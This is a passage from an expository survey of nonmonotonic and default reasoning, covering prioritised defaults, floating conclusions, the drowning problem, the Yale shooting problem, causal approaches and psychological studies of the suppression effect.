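Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter's rule starts with a guess at the final result, much as Reiter's logic does. We take every order whose condition holds according to the guess, delete its condition, and run the greedy procedure on those orders. If we guess "heat on, window open", all three orders become unconditional. The procedure applies the Colonel's order first, which opens the window, skips the Major's because it conflicts with the Colonel's, and then applies the Captain's, which turns on the heat. The result matches the guess. If we guess "heat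 on, window shut", the same three orders again lead to an open window, so the guess fails.

Liao and colleagues also describe a method, based on work by Jörg Hansen, that first selects the orders the corporal can obey together, starting with the highest-ranked. He can obey both the Colonel and the Major by leaving the heat off.

| Method | Result | Whose order he disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Heat on, window shut | The Colonel's |
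| Brewka and Eiter | Heat on, window open | The Major's |
| Hansen | Window shut, heat left off | The Captain's |

Brewka and Eiter reject the greedy answer. Horty also rejects it, and favours turning on the heat and opening the window. But Hansen's method does best if the aim is to disobey only the most junior officer possible.

Delgrande and Schaub think the ranking is at fault. They treat a priority as an instruction about which default to apply first, so a rule that depends on the heat being on cannot come before the rule that turns it on, just as a mathematician cannot prove a theorem before the lemmas it needs, even if the theorem is more important. Their logic gives no preferred extension for a ranking of this form. Brewka and Eiter's approach can also fail to give a preferred result, so *Preferred answer sets for extended logic programs* adds a weaker version that guarantees one whenever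 the program has an answer set.

The dispute is mostly about what a ranking is for. If a ranking gives the order in which to draw conclusions, Delgrande and Schaub are right that this ranking makes no sense. But military rank determines whose wishes matter more, and an army can easily issue these three orders.

### Weakest link or last link

The same choice arises when a reasoner compares whole arguments. Under the weakest-link principle, an argument is as strong as its weakest defeasible step or premise. Under the last-link principle, an argument's strength depends only on its last defeasible step, or on its premises if it has no such step. Liao and colleagues prove that, when no two orders have the same rank, the weakest-link principle gives the greedy answer and the last-link principle gives Brewka and Eiter's.

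Suppose a blurred photograph is weak evidence that an animal is a penguin, and "penguins do not fly" is a very strong default. A keeper says that the animal flies, and the keeper's word is moderately strong evidence. On the weakest-link principle, we conclude that the animal flies, because the photograph is weaker evidence than the keeper's word. On the last-link principle, we conclude that it does not, because the argument from the photograph ends with the default about penguins, which is stronger than the keeper's word.

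The weakest-link answer seems clearly better here, because a blurred photograph is no better as evidence just because penguins are reliably flightless. The last-link principle is more plausible for orders. The Colonel's order applies whenever the heat is on, so it keeps its authority even if a lower-ranking captain had the heat turned on. The choice between the two principles therefore also depends on the purpose of the reasoning.

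An argument with several branches can have several last links, so a reasoner also needs a way to compare sets of links. Sanjay Modgil and Henry Prakken consider two ways in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018). On the "elitist" comparison, a set is weaker if one of its members is weaker than every member of the other set. On the "democratic" comparison, a set is weaker if each of its members is weaker than some member of the other set.

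Neither principle takes account of the order of strict and defeasible steps, which Marilyn Ford showed can matter. Suppose that most residents of a hostel are students and that all students travel free. Then most residents travel free. Suppose also that all the residents are adults and that most adults pay. Those two facts don't guarantee that even one resident pays. The first argument is therefore better, even if both "most" statements are equally reliable.

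### When nothing decides

If no priority settles a conflict, a reasoner can be credulous or sceptical. Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, distinguishes two credulous policies. The first is to pick one extension. People often do this, and it can be sensible, but it does not determine what follows from a theory, because someone else may pick a different extension. The second is to accept every statement that at least one extension contains. A reasoner then accepts both "Nixon is a pacifist" and "Nixon is not a pacifist", but not their conjunction, since no extension contains it. Putting "there is good reason to believe that" in front of each conclusion removes the contradiction, but does not settle whether Nixon is a pacifist.

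A sceptic accepts only what every extension contains, which gives a single consistent set of beliefs. In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) argue that this is too cautious for reasoning about norms, because it rules out viable obligations too early. Suppose someone has promised to meet Ann at noon and to meet Bob at noon on the other side of town. A sceptic can conclude neither that they ought to meet Ann nor that they ought to meet Bob. A credulous reasoner at least has two acceptable plans to choose between.

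This is a good reason to be credulous when choosing what to do, but it does not apply to someone who wants to know whether Nixon was a pacifist. So the choice depends on the purpose of the reasoning. Even when choosing what to do, the sceptic can rule out staying at home, because one extension contains "meet Ann" and the other contains "meet Bob", so both contain "meet Ann or meet Bob".

### Conclusions that both sides support

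David Makinson and Karl Schlechta used the term "floating conclusions" for conclusions that every extension contains, but for different and conflicting reasons. In the standard example, Quakers are normally doves, Republicans are normally hawks, and nobody is both a dove and a hawk. All doves and all hawks are politically extreme about the use of military force. Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. He is a dove in one extension and a hawk in the other, so both extensions contain the conclusion that he is politically extreme.

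A sceptic who accepts the statements common to both extensions concludes that Nixon is extreme, because one extension reaches that conclusion through "dove" and the other through "hawk". A sceptic who accepts only the arguments common to every accepted set does not reach it, since neither argument is in both sets. Matthew Ginsberg used the example in 1987 against the inheritance networks of Horty, Thomason and Touretzky, which do not support the conclusion that Nixon is extreme.

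Horty replied that it is reasonable to withhold the conclusion, since a Quaker Republican might be a moderate rather than a dove or a hawk. In Horty's main example, a person's dying parents each have half a million dollars to leave. The person wants to put a large deposit on a yacht, and will lose it unless at least one legacy arrives. The person's brother, who is extremely reliable, writes that their father is leaving his money to the brother and their mother is leaving hers to the person. The equally reliable sister writes that their mother is leaving her money to the sister and their father is leaving his to the person. In both extensions the person inherits half a million dollars. But one of the siblings must be wrong, so perhaps both are, and the person will get nothing.

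To persuade doubters, Horty imagines that only the brother's letter has arrived and that the person reasonably trusts it. If the sister's letter then arrives and ought to make the person any less confident of inheriting, a floating conclusion is less secure than one that rests on a single unopposed argument.

One could avoid the conclusion by splitting each letter into two claims, one about each parent. This produces four extensions, and in one of them the person inherits nothing. Horty calls this "wishful formalization", because it adjusts the premises to get the desired answer.

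Prakken thinks the yacht example contains a hidden default, and that making it explicit is legitimate. A contradiction between two witnesses undercuts the inference from what each says. If one witness says the suspect stabbed the victim and another says the suspect shot the victim, we should not conclude that the suspect killed the victim. But some conflicts cast no doubt on the sources. Brygt Rykkje was born in the Netherlands, which suggests he is Dutch, and has a Norwegian name, which suggests he is Norwegian. Both the Dutch and the Norwegians tend to like ice skating, so he probably does too.

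A rough calculation supports Prakken's diagnosis. Suppose that, before the letters, the person was equally likely to inherit from both parents, only the father, only the mother, or neither. Each sibling reports the correct possibility 99% of the time, and otherwise reports one of the other three at random. After the brother's letter, the chance of inheriting nothing is about 0.33%. If the siblings make mistakes independently, the sister's letter lowers it to about 0.17%, so the conflict makes the yacht a safer purchase. But if there is also a 1% chance that both siblings are guessing at random, perhaps because their parents misled them, the sister's letter raises the chance of inheriting nothing from about 0.6% to about 7%. Horty's intuition is therefore right only if the conflict is a sign that something has gone wrong with both sources.

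Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, propose accepting floating conclusions by default, except when the conflict discredits the sources, as with the yacht, or when there is a plausible compromise from which the conclusion does not follow. For example, people tend to live where they work and where their spouse lives. If Mary works in Vancouver and her husband lives in Toronto, she presumably lives in one city or the other. But if Carol works in College Park, Maryland, and her husband works in Alexandria, Virginia, they may well live between the two in Washington. The defaults have the same form in both cases, and the conclusions differ only because of geography.

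A compromise between conflicting claims matters only if it would make their shared conclusion false. If Anna says a cup is red and Ben says it is yellow, it may be orange, so we should not conclude that it is a primary colour. But we can still conclude that its colour has a longer wavelength than blue. Likewise, a moderate Nixon would not be politically extreme, but he could still be politically active.

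The consequences of error matter as well. With a 7% chance of inheriting nothing, a one-dollar deposit on the yacht is sensible, but a ruinous one may not be. Horty accepts that people would act on the floating conclusion if the deposit were a dollar, but points out that a logic that accounts for this has to grade its conclusions, not just sort them into those that follow and those that don't. Courts face a similar choice. Suppose there is stolen jewellery in a man's car, and he either stole it or bought it from the thief, both of which are crimes. According to Schuster and colleagues, a German court may convict him of the crime with the lesser penalty, while a Dutch court needs evidence of which one he committed.

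### How far an unresolved conflict reaches

An unresolved conflict can also affect later steps in the reasoning. Prakken illustrates this with a man called Dixon, who is a Quaker and a Republican and lives in Chicago. The defaults are:

- Quakers are pacifists;
- Republicans are not pacifists;
- pacifists do not own guns;
- people who live in Chicago own guns.

The defaults about Quakers and Republicans are equally strong, and the default about pacifists is stronger than the one about Chicago. Does Dixon own a gun?

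A reasoner who blocks ambiguity settles each question before going on to the next. Nothing decides whether Dixon is a pacifist, so the reasoner cannot use the default about pacifists. Only the default about Chicago is left, and the reasoner concludes that Dixon owns a gun. A reasoner who propagates ambiguity keeps in mind that Dixon may be a pacifist, in which case he probably has no gun, and so draws no conclusion. Makinson and Schlechta call the argument that he has no gun because he is a pacifist a zombie, since nobody accepts it but it can still keep a reasoner from concluding that he owns one.

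Horty's networks block ambiguity, and so does Nute's defeasible logic unless the designer chooses otherwise. Makinson, Schlechta and Prakken favour propagating it. Prakken calls Horty's scepticism self-defeating in this case, because a policy meant to be especially cautious leads to a definite belief about the gun that other sceptics would not form.

Rejecting floating conclusions does not commit anyone to blocking ambiguity:

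| What the sceptic accepts | Is Nixon extreme? | Does Dixon own a gun? |
|---|---|---|
| Statements in every extension | Yes | No conclusion |
| Arguments in every preferred set | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Arguments in Dung's grounded set | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Arguments in Horty's network | No conclusion | Yes |

Blocking makes sense in a procedure where an unproved claim no longer counts, as when a party to a lawsuit fails to meet the burden of proof. It is harder to defend when the goal is to find out whether Dixon has a gun, because the possibility that he is a pacifist is still relevant evidence.

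Even Prakken lets us disregard an unresolved conflict when it discredits both sources. Suppose one spy reports that the enemy has retreated to the mountains, and another reports that it has retreated to the forest. By default, the mountains are safe. If the two reports undercut each other, no argument remains that the mountains are dangerous, so Prakken concludes that they are safe. A commander marking a map might accept this conclusion too, but a commander about to send troops through the mountains should want better evidence.

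## How far one exception spreads, and what persists through change

An exception to one default can cast doubt on other defaults that it does not contradict. Suppose we know that Tweety, an adult female bird, does not fly, but we do not know why. By default, such a bird also has wings, lays eggs and has strong flight muscles. Nothing we know contradicts any of these defaults, but it is not obvious that we should still presume all of them.

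### One exception drowns the rest

Rational closure drops all three. Being a bird is not exceptional, so these defaults and "birds fly" all have rank 0. "Tweety is a bird that does not fly" contradicts "birds fly", so it first becomes consistent in round 1, and by then the method has set aside every default about birds. A flightless bird therefore has rank 1 whether or not it has wings, and because the ranks are equal, we can't conclude that Tweety has wings. The same goes for the eggs and the muscles.

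Researchers call this the drowning problem, because a single exception blocks every default about the same class. Lehmann explains it by separating two presumptions. The presumption of typicality is that a bird is typical unless there is reason to think otherwise, and it lets us conclude that green birds fly. The presumption of independence is that a bird that is untypical in one respect is still typical in others. Rational closure includes only the first. Tan (2013), in *Exceptional Subclasses in Qualitative Probability*, points out that a version of System Z that gives defaults different strengths still has the problem.

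Default logic still lets us conclude that Tweety has wings, lays eggs and has strong flight muscles. Each default has its own consistency condition, and "Tweety does not fly" contradicts only the one about flying. The only extension therefore contains all three conclusions.

Drowning is a practical problem for ontologies, where exceptional subclasses are common. *A Polynomial Time Subsumption Algorithm for Nominal Safe ELO⊥ under Rational Closure* (2018) gives the example of mammalian red blood cells, which have no nucleus, unlike those of other vertebrates. Under rational closure, the mammalian cells inherit none of the typical properties of vertebrate red blood cells, so a program could not infer by default, for instance, that they carry haemoglobin. *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* (2026) finds the same problem in a new logic for reasoning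 about different points of view.

### Adding up the violations

Rational closure ranks a situation only by the most serious default it violates. A flightless bird without wings has the same rank as a flightless bird with wings, even though the first violates two defaults of rank 0 and the second violates only one. The repairs take the other violations into account.

Hector Geffner and Judea Pearl proposed conditional entailment in 1992. It compares situations by the sets of defaults they satisfy. A situation in which Tweety has wings satisfies every default that the same situation without wings would satisfy, plus "birds have wings", so it is more normal. When neither set contains the other, more specific defaults can take priority, so penguins still do not fly.

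Another repair returns to probabilities that approach 1. Many probability functions give every default a probability of at least 1 − ε, and they disagree about wings on flightless birds. Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl, in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, choose the one with the greatest entropy,

H = −Σ P(w) log P(w),

where the sum is over all situations w. Entropy is highest when probability is spread as evenly as possible, so this choice adds as little as it can to what the defaults require.

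As ε shrinks, the calculation reduces to whole numbers. Each default r has a weight κ(r), and the abnormality of a situation is the total weight of the defaults it violates. If each default can be violated without violating any other, the weights satisfy

κ(r) = 1 + the lowest total weight of any situation that conforms to r,

where a situation conforms to "birds fly" if it contains a flying bird. Take the defaults that birds fly, birds have wings, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly. A flying, winged bird that is not a penguin violates nothing, so the first two defaults have weight 1. Even the most normal flightless penguin violates "birds fly", so "penguins do not fly" has weight 1 + 1 = 2. "Penguins are birds" has weight 2 for the same reason. The possibilities for a penguin include:

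| The penguin is | Defaults violated | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| A flightless bird with wings | Birds fly | 1 |
| A flightless bird without wings | Birds fly; birds have wings | 2 |
| A flying bird with wings | Penguins do not fly | 2 |
| Flightless, wingless and not a bird | Penguins are birds | 2 |

The first row has the lowest total, so penguins have wings.

Lehmann's lexicographic closure also counts violations, and it agrees with maximum entropy about the wings, but the two methods differ about a penguin known to have no wings. By maximum entropy, the second and fourth rows tie, so the penguin may or may not be a bird. In the lexicographic closure, violating one higher-ranked default is worse than violating any number of lower-ranked ones, so the penguin is still a bird. In *Connecting Lexicographic with Maximum Entropy Entailment*, Bourne and Parsons show that maximum entropy gives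 the lexicographic closure if the defaults have certain strengths. They prefer maximum entropy partly because a designer can choose other strengths.

These methods take more computation than rational closure. Rational closure needs at most a quadratic number of consistency tests, while the lexicographic closure may have to compare exponentially many sets of defaults. Lehmann describes rational closure as a "quick and dirty approximation" to the lexicographic closure. *Reasoning about exceptions in ontologies* (2018) proposes a compromise that supports fewer conclusions than the lexicographic closure but avoids generating all of these sets.

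### The short Swede

The repairs also make conclusions depend on how the defaults are written. Suppose Swedes are normally tall, Swedes are normally fair, and Jon is a short Swede. Jon violates only the first default if he is fair but both if he is dark, so conditional entailment and maximum entropy imply that he is fair.

If we replace the two defaults with one, "Swedes are normally tall and fair", Jon is an exception to it because he is short, whatever the colour of his hair, so we can conclude nothing about his hair. The same happens in default logic, where Jon's height violates the combined default's consistency condition. Yet the six rules of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor make the two versions equivalent. Rational closure treats them alike, but only because it draws no conclusion about Jon's hair from either.

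With a fixed list of defaults, Lehmann's relation between facts and conclusions obeys the rules cut, cautious monotony and rational monotony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's claim that every such repair loses cumulativity, meaning cut and cautious monotony, is therefore too strong. However, adding a default to the list may change the conclusions, even if the list already implies that default.

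One of Lehmann's abstract examples shows this when applied to Swedes. The two separate defaults imply that a Swede is normally tall if and only if fair. Suppose we add this as a third default. A short, fair Swede now violates the height default and the new one, while a short, dark Swede violates the height and hair defaults. Because each violates two defaults, the lexicographic closure no longer supports the conclusion that Jon is fair, even though the third default added no information.

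Goldszmidt and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity could be useful, because a writer could use separate defaults for independent properties and a combined default for related ones. This works if whoever writes the defaults knows the convention and which properties are related. It won't work for defaults collected from ordinary text, where people choose between "tall and fair" and two separate sentences for reasons of style.

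### When an exception should spread

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a growning number of authors think that nobody should "solve" the drowning problem. Their main example is Tweety's flight muscles. A bird that does not fly may well have weak flight muscles, so we should not keep presuming that Tweety's are strong. Suppose that 90 birds in 100 fly, and that exactly those 90 have strong flight muscles. Then "birds fly" and "birds have strong flight muscles" each have a probability of 0.9, but no flightless bird has strong flight muscles.

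This is a good objection to default logic and to the repairs, all of which keep the default about muscles, but a weaker defence of rational closure, which gets the muscles right only by giving up the default about eggs as well. Francis Jeffry Pelletier and Renée Elio argue that people decide such cases by looking for an explanation of the exception, and the reason Tweety does not fly does seem to matter. If Tweety's wing is in a cast, its muscles are probably normal. Penguins, which swim with their wings, have powerful muscles. The four defaults contain none of this information, so no method that uses only the defaults can treat the eggs and the muscles differently.

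### The gun that unloads itself

The same lack of information also makes prediction difficult. McCarthy and Hayes met this difficulty in describing actions and called it the frame problem. Painting a table changes its colour, but the table stays where it is, the lamp stays lit and the door stays shut. A reasoner can't deduce these last three facts from the new colour. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 facts, a complete description might need nearly 100,000 statements about what does not change. The obvious remedy is a default rule that a fact true before an event is also true after it.

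Hanks and McDermott tested this default on the story of the loaded gun, now called the Yale shooting problem. *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), the journal version of their paper, defines the general task as working out which facts hold after a series of events, given the initial facts and some notion of causality. Someone loads the gun, waits and then fires it at a person, so there are three presumptions of persistence:

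1. The victim is alive before the wait, and so is alive after it.
2. The gun is loaded before the wait, and so is loaded after it.
3. The victim is alive before the shot, and so is alive after it.

It is also a strict law that a living victim shot with a loaded gun dies, and that nobody comes back to life. The three presumptions cannot all hold, but any two can:

| Outcome | Gun after the wait | Victim after the wait | Victim after the shot | Presumption broken |
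|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Loaded | Alive | Dead | 3 |
| The gun unloads itself | Unloaded | Alive | Alive | 2 |
| The victim dies during the wait | Loaded | Dead | Dead | 1 |

Each outcome breaks one presumption, so minimising exceptions alone does not favour any of them. Reiter's logic rules out the third, because nothing supports the belief that Fred dies early, but it has one extension for each of the other two. *Temporal Projection and Explanation* makes a similar point about minimising abnormality. We can derive only that either Fred dies after the shot or waiting unloads the gun.

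The repairs for the drowning problem do not help here. Under maximum entropy, each presumption has weight 1, so the three outcomes tie. Goldszmidt and colleagues call the failure to use causal information the method's main weakness. Rational closure does even worse. A living victim and a loaded gun at the start already conflict with the three presumptions taken together, so it discards all three, and we can't conclude that the victim survives the wait.

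### Late changes and caused changes

One solution, chronological minimisation, is to prefer histories in which changes happen as late as possible. In the intended outcome, everything persists until the shot. In the other two, something changes during the wait, so we reject them.

Preferring late changes works for prediction but not for explanation. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, consider a gun that is loaded at one time and found unloaded much later. If those times are Monday and Friday, the preference implies that the gun stayed loaded until just before someone checked it on Friday. We should conclude only that it was unloaded at some point in between.

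Another solution makes the law about shooting work in only one direction. In the unwanted extension, the gun seems to unload itself because the reasoner uses the law backwards. The reasoner first presumes that the victim survives both the wait and the shot, then infers that the gun was not loaded. If we write the law as a rule of inference that leads only from "the victim is alive and the gun is loaded" to "the victim dies", nothing supports the belief that the gun is unloaded, and only the intended extension remains.

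Norman McCain and Hudson Turner made this direction explicit in 1997 with causal rules, which state when a fact has a sufficient cause. For the shooting, we need two kinds of rule:

- if a fact holds before an event and still holds after it, its holding afterwards has a cause;
- if someone fires a loaded gun at a living victim, the victim's death has a cause.

McCain and Turner then accept only histories in which every fact has a cause, apart from facts that the designer exempts, such as the initial ones. In the intended history, the gun is still loaded and the victim still alive after the wait, so the first rule gives both facts a cause. The second rule gives the death a cause. In the history where the gun unloads itself, it was loaded before the wait, so the first rule gives no cause for its being unloaded afterwards, and no other rule does either. They therefore reject that history, and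 they reject the early death for the same reason.

Under these two rules, however, a gun loaded on Monday could never be empty on Friday. To allow for this, the designer has to add an unloading event and exempt it from needing a cause. But then someone might have unloaded the gun during the wait in the original story. Ruling this out requires a further presumption that no events happened except those mentioned in the story. So causal rules solve the shooting problem without a preference for late changes, but they still depend on a default about which events occurred.

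### Which facts bear on which

For the flightless bird, we need to know whether an exception about flight affects the default about muscles. For the gun, we need to know that surviving the shot depends on whether the gun is loaded, and that waiting does not change whether it is loaded. The defaults alone don't include this information in either case. Geffner's *Causal Default Reasoning* similarly attributes the weakness of minimising exceptions to missing preferences, some based on specificity and others on causation.

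The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described a relation that can supply some of the missing information. Once we know the immediate causes of an event, other facts tell us nothing more about whether it happens, unless they are among its effects. The immediate causes are said to screen off the other facts. Goldszmidt and Pearl turn this into a rule for defaults. Let C state all the direct causes of x, and let y be about facts that are not effects of x. Then, provided that C, x and y are consistent,

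if C ⇒ x, then C ∧ y ⇒ x.

In the shooting problem, the gun is loaded after the wait only because it was loaded before. The rule therefore protects the second presumption, that the gun stays loaded, from facts about the victim's earlier state. It protects the first presumption in the same way. It doesn't protect the third, that the victim stays alive, because whether the victim is alive after the shot depends on the gun as well as on whether the victim was alive before. The third presumption fails, and the victim dies.

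The rule also lets us keep the default about eggs if being an adult female bird causes Tweety to lay eggs and failing to fly is not an effect of laying them. It does not justify keeping the default about muscles, because weak muscles can cause a bird not to fly. Nor does it justify keeping the default about wings, since a bird that lost its wings could not fly. We can still presume that Tweety has wings, but only because nearly all flightless birds have them. Screening-off therefore identifies some defaults that we can keep despite an exception, but it does not show that the others fail.

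Pearl's sprinkler example shows why the direction of causation matters. If the sprinkler is on, the pavement is normally wet. If the pavement is wet, it is normally raining, and the pavement is normally slippery. When the sprinkler is on, we should conclude that the pavement is slippery but not that it is raining. Yet both conclusions follow in default logic and rational closure, because the defaults about rain and slipperiness have the same form. Wetness causes slipperiness, so the pavement is normally slippery whatever made it wet. But wetness is only evidence of rain, and the sprinkler undercuts that evidence by giving the wetness another cause.

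Suppose it rains on 20 days in 100, and the sprinkler runs on 5 days, one of them rainy. The pavement is wet on 24 days, so the probability of rain given a wet pavement is 20/24, or 0.83. On days when the sprinkler runs, the probability of rain is 1/5, or 0.2, the same as on any other day.

Goldszmidt and Pearl also build screening-off into the ranks. They give each fact a degree of surprise that depends only on its direct causes, and add them up to get the surprise of a whole situation. In their version of the shooting problem, turning the key normally starts a car, but not if the battery is dead, and leaving the headlights on for twelve hours normally drains the battery. Someone leaves the lights on and then turns the key. If the battery is dead and the car does not start, neither fact is surprising given its causes, so the total is 0. If the battery works and the car starts, the state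 of the battery is surprising, so the total is at least 1. The first total is lower, so we conclude that the car will not start. The other methods they compare, which ignore causal direction, leave both outcomes open.

The same model distinguishes observing a fact from bringing it about. Finding the battery dead suggests that the lights were left on, but draining it on purpose does not, because that action replaces the usual causes of a dead battery. "The battery is dead" is true in both cases, so a reasoner who knew only this fact and the defaults could not tell whether to conclude that the lights were left on.

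A designer still has to supply the causal information, and nobody can check whether every pair of facts is related. In 1995 Fangzhen Lin applied circumscription to causation, so that a reasoner presumes there is no causal relation unless it has reason to think otherwise. For example, someone who did not know what flight muscles are for would presume that a flightless bird has strong ones, and would have to reconsider after learning how birds fly.

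## How people reason with exceptions

The logicians who disagreed about Tweety and Nixon relied mostly on their own intuitions. Pelletier and Elio (1997), in *What Should Default Reasoning Be, by Default*, complain that AI researchers justify their logics by pointing to people's skill at default reasoning but don't use data about it. Psychologists have collected such data since the 1980s.

### One more condition

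In *Suppressing Valid Inferences with Conditionals*, Byrne (1989) showed that people can withhold even a deductively valid conclusion. In one of her arguments, the premises were that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one.

Byrne gave people the premises "If she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library" and "She has an essay to write." Virtually everyone agreed that she will study late in the library. This inference, from "if A, then B" and A to B, is called modus ponens. When Byrne added a third premise, "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library," only 38% accepted the conclusion, although both original premises were still there. Psychologists call this the suppression effect.

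The result has held up. In *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, Cariani and Rips (2015) compared the experiments in six publications and found that typically about half of participants accept modus ponens when a premise of this kind is present. In *How knowledge interferes with reasoning*, Neth and Beller (1999) replicated the effect.

Suppression depends on what the extra premise is about. Suppose Alicia got wet if it was raining, and it was raining. Adding "if Alicia forgot her umbrella, she got wet" makes people doubt that she got wet, because it suggests that rain alone may not be enough. Adding "if she fell into the pond, she got wet" has almost no effect, because falling into the pond is just another way of getting wet. Both additions have the form "if C, then B", so a theory based only on logical form cannot explain the difference.

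The pond does affect a different inference. Many people who are told that Alicia got wet conclude that it was raining, which does not follow. They do so less often after reading about the pond, but not after reading about the umbrella. Cariani and Rips warn that there are fewer data on this inference than on modus ponens.

### What comes to mind

Byrne supplied the extra condition herself, but in 1991 Denise Cummins and colleagues studied what happens when people have to think of one. A disabling condition stops B from happening even though A has happened. For example, "if Ann waters the plant, it will grow" brings to mind frost, disease and poor soil, but "if Ann jumps into the pool, she will get wet" brings to mind almost nothing. People are less willing to apply modus ponens to conditionals of the first kind, even if nobody mentions an obstacle. Cariani and Rips note that such experiments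 give more variable results than those that state the condition.

People also differ in how easily they think of exceptions. In *Suppression and Belief Revision*, Dieussaert and colleagues describe experiments in which participants produced disabling conditions for some conditionals and then judged inferences from others. Participants who were better at producing them less often accepted modus ponens and modus tollens, the inference from "if A, then B" and "not B" to "not A". Since the two tasks used different conditionals, the result reflects a general tendency to think of exceptions, not just knowledge of a particular topic.

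*Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025) extends this research to mathematics, where a true generalisation has no exceptions and so no disabling conditions. For example, if two numbers are even, their sum is even. People can still wrongly infer from an even sum that the numbers added were even, but they are less likely to do so if they think of a counterexample such as 3 + 5 = 8.

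### Why people withhold the conclusion

Byrne explained suppression in terms of mental models, which are a person's mental representations of possibilities. "If the library stays open" reminds people that the student might have an essay to write and find the library shut. The conclusion is false in that case, so they reject it. Byrne, Espino and Santamaría tested this explanation against its rivals in four further experiments, reported in *Counterexamples and the suppression of inferences* (1999).

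On the probabilistic account, people treat "if A, then B" as a claim that B is probable given A. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 0.95 probability that a student will study late if she has an essay to write. They lower it to 0.7 when reminded that libraries close. They are still certain that she has an essay to write, so their confidence that she will study late also falls to 0.7, and they may no longer be willing to say that this conclusion follows.

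Stenning and van Lambalgen (2008), in *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science*, use logic programming instead. They read the first premise as a rule with a built-in exception clause, much like McCarthy's:

studiesLate ← essay, not abnormal.

People assume that a situation is normal unless the premises give them a reason to think otherwise. The original premises alone give no such reason, so the conclusion follows. When people read about the library, they add the condition that the situation is abnormal if the library is shut. They cannot tell from the premises whether it is shut, so they can no longer assume that the situation is normal.

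A premise such as "if she has a textbook to read, she will study late" adds a separate rule for the same conclusion and no new abnormality, so modus ponens still applies. The account also explains the classically invalid inference from "she is studying late" to "she has an essay to write." The inference follows if essays are the only known reason for studying late, but not once the textbook rule adds another possible reason.

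All three accounts therefore predict the basic pattern, so experiments have to separate them in other ways, such as by testing whether suppression comes in degrees. On the probabilistic account, the possibility that the library is closed should hardly affect the conclusion if the library almost never closes. In their simplest forms, the other two accounts imply that any obstacle people take seriously blocks the conclusion, however unlikely it is. Da Silva Neves, Bonnefon and Raufaste, in *Rationality in human nonmonotonic inference*, cite several studies in which the strength of people's belief in the premises carried over to the conclusion. This favours the probabilistic account, but not decisively, because average confidence would also fall by degrees if each person's reasoning were all or nothing and more likely obstacles occurred to more people.

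Another test is to tell people to assume the premises are true. If suppression occurred only because people doubted the first premise, this instruction should remove it. Cariani and Rips told 47 students that a conclusion follows logically only if it must be true whenever the statements above it are true, and suppression still occurred. Some students may have ignored the instruction. If not, the extra premise must have changed how they interpreted the first premise, as Stenning and van Lambalgen propose.

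In Cariani and Rips's version of this idea, "if A, then B" means that B is true in every A-situation under consideration, and mentioning an umbrella brings more situations into consideration. Their conditional is strict, so modus ponens is valid in any fixed context. A deductivist can welcome this explanation because it treats suppression as a change in the premises. The suppression effect therefore shows that people withdraw conclusions, but not that they use a nonmonotonic logic.

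Sieghard Beller and colleagues propose a model in which people weigh what they know about a topic against the form of the argument. By fitting the model to people's answers, researchers can estimate how much each contributes to a suppression effect.

### The benchmark problems

In 1989 the computer scientist Vladimir Lifschitz published 25 benchmark problems for nonmonotonic logics, with the answers that researchers generally accepted. In the simplest problem, blocks A and B are heavy, heavy blocks are normally on the table, and A is not on the table. The expected answer is that B is on the table, because an exception for one block should not affect another.

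In *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, Elio and Pelletier (1993) gave 80 psychology students four problems of this type, disguised as stories about topics like electric drills and confidential bids. The students wrote their own answers and could say "can't tell". They gave the expected answer 58.5% of the time, said "can't tell" 17.6% of the time, and 10% of the time inferred that the second object was like the exception.

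Details that the logics treat as irrelevant strongly affected people's answers. When people were told only that the first object was not in its usual place, and nothing about similarities between the two objects, 76% of answers followed the default. When they were told where the first object was and which features the two shared, only 45% did.

Elio and Pelletier (1996), in *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions*, then asked which similarities matter. In one of their stories, medical journals are usually in the health sciences library, but *Cardiac News* is in a departmental reading room. Where is *Drug Developments*? Some participants read nothing about what the journals had in common. Others read that both were Canadian monthlies with light-blue covers. A third group read that both were expensive, often stolen and in daily use by graduate students, which might explain why a department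 would keep them in its own room. Each group had 23 people, who answered four problems each:

| What the two objects share | Follows the default | Breaks the default | Other answer | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stated | 70% | 12% | 11% | 7% |
| Superficial features | 54% | 18% | 25% | 3% |
| Features that may explain the exception | 45% | 19% | 15% | 21% |

People applied the default least often when the shared features might explain the exception. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people try to explain why the default failed in one case and then check whether the explanation applies to the next. A defender of the logics can reply that these people were using extra defaults, such as "departments keep expensive journals that are often stolen in their own rooms". With that default added, Reiter's logic would also block the expected answer or at least produce a conflict. The experiment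 is better evidence about which information people bring to a problem than about how they reason from a fixed set of information.

One of the 1993 problems resembles the disputed drowning problem. Heavy blocks are normally on the table and normally red, but heavy block A is not on the table and heavy block B is not red. The expected answer is that B is on the table. When students answered for themselves, only 44% of their answers agreed, compared with 60% or more for the other three problems. People may expect an object that is unusual in one way to be unusual in others, though the students did not have to explain their answers.

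Elio and Pelletier also ran a pilot study of conflicting defaults. Half the participants gave a definite answer about Republican Quakers, divided equally between hawk and pacifist, although every nonmonotonic theory Elio and Pelletier knew of favoured "can't tell". When participants were also told that both hawks and pacifists are normally politically active, they concluded that Republican Quakers are too. This is a floating conclusion, so their answer agrees with Makinson and Schlechta's kind of sceptic rather than with Horty. But it is an easy case, since a moderate can also be politically active.

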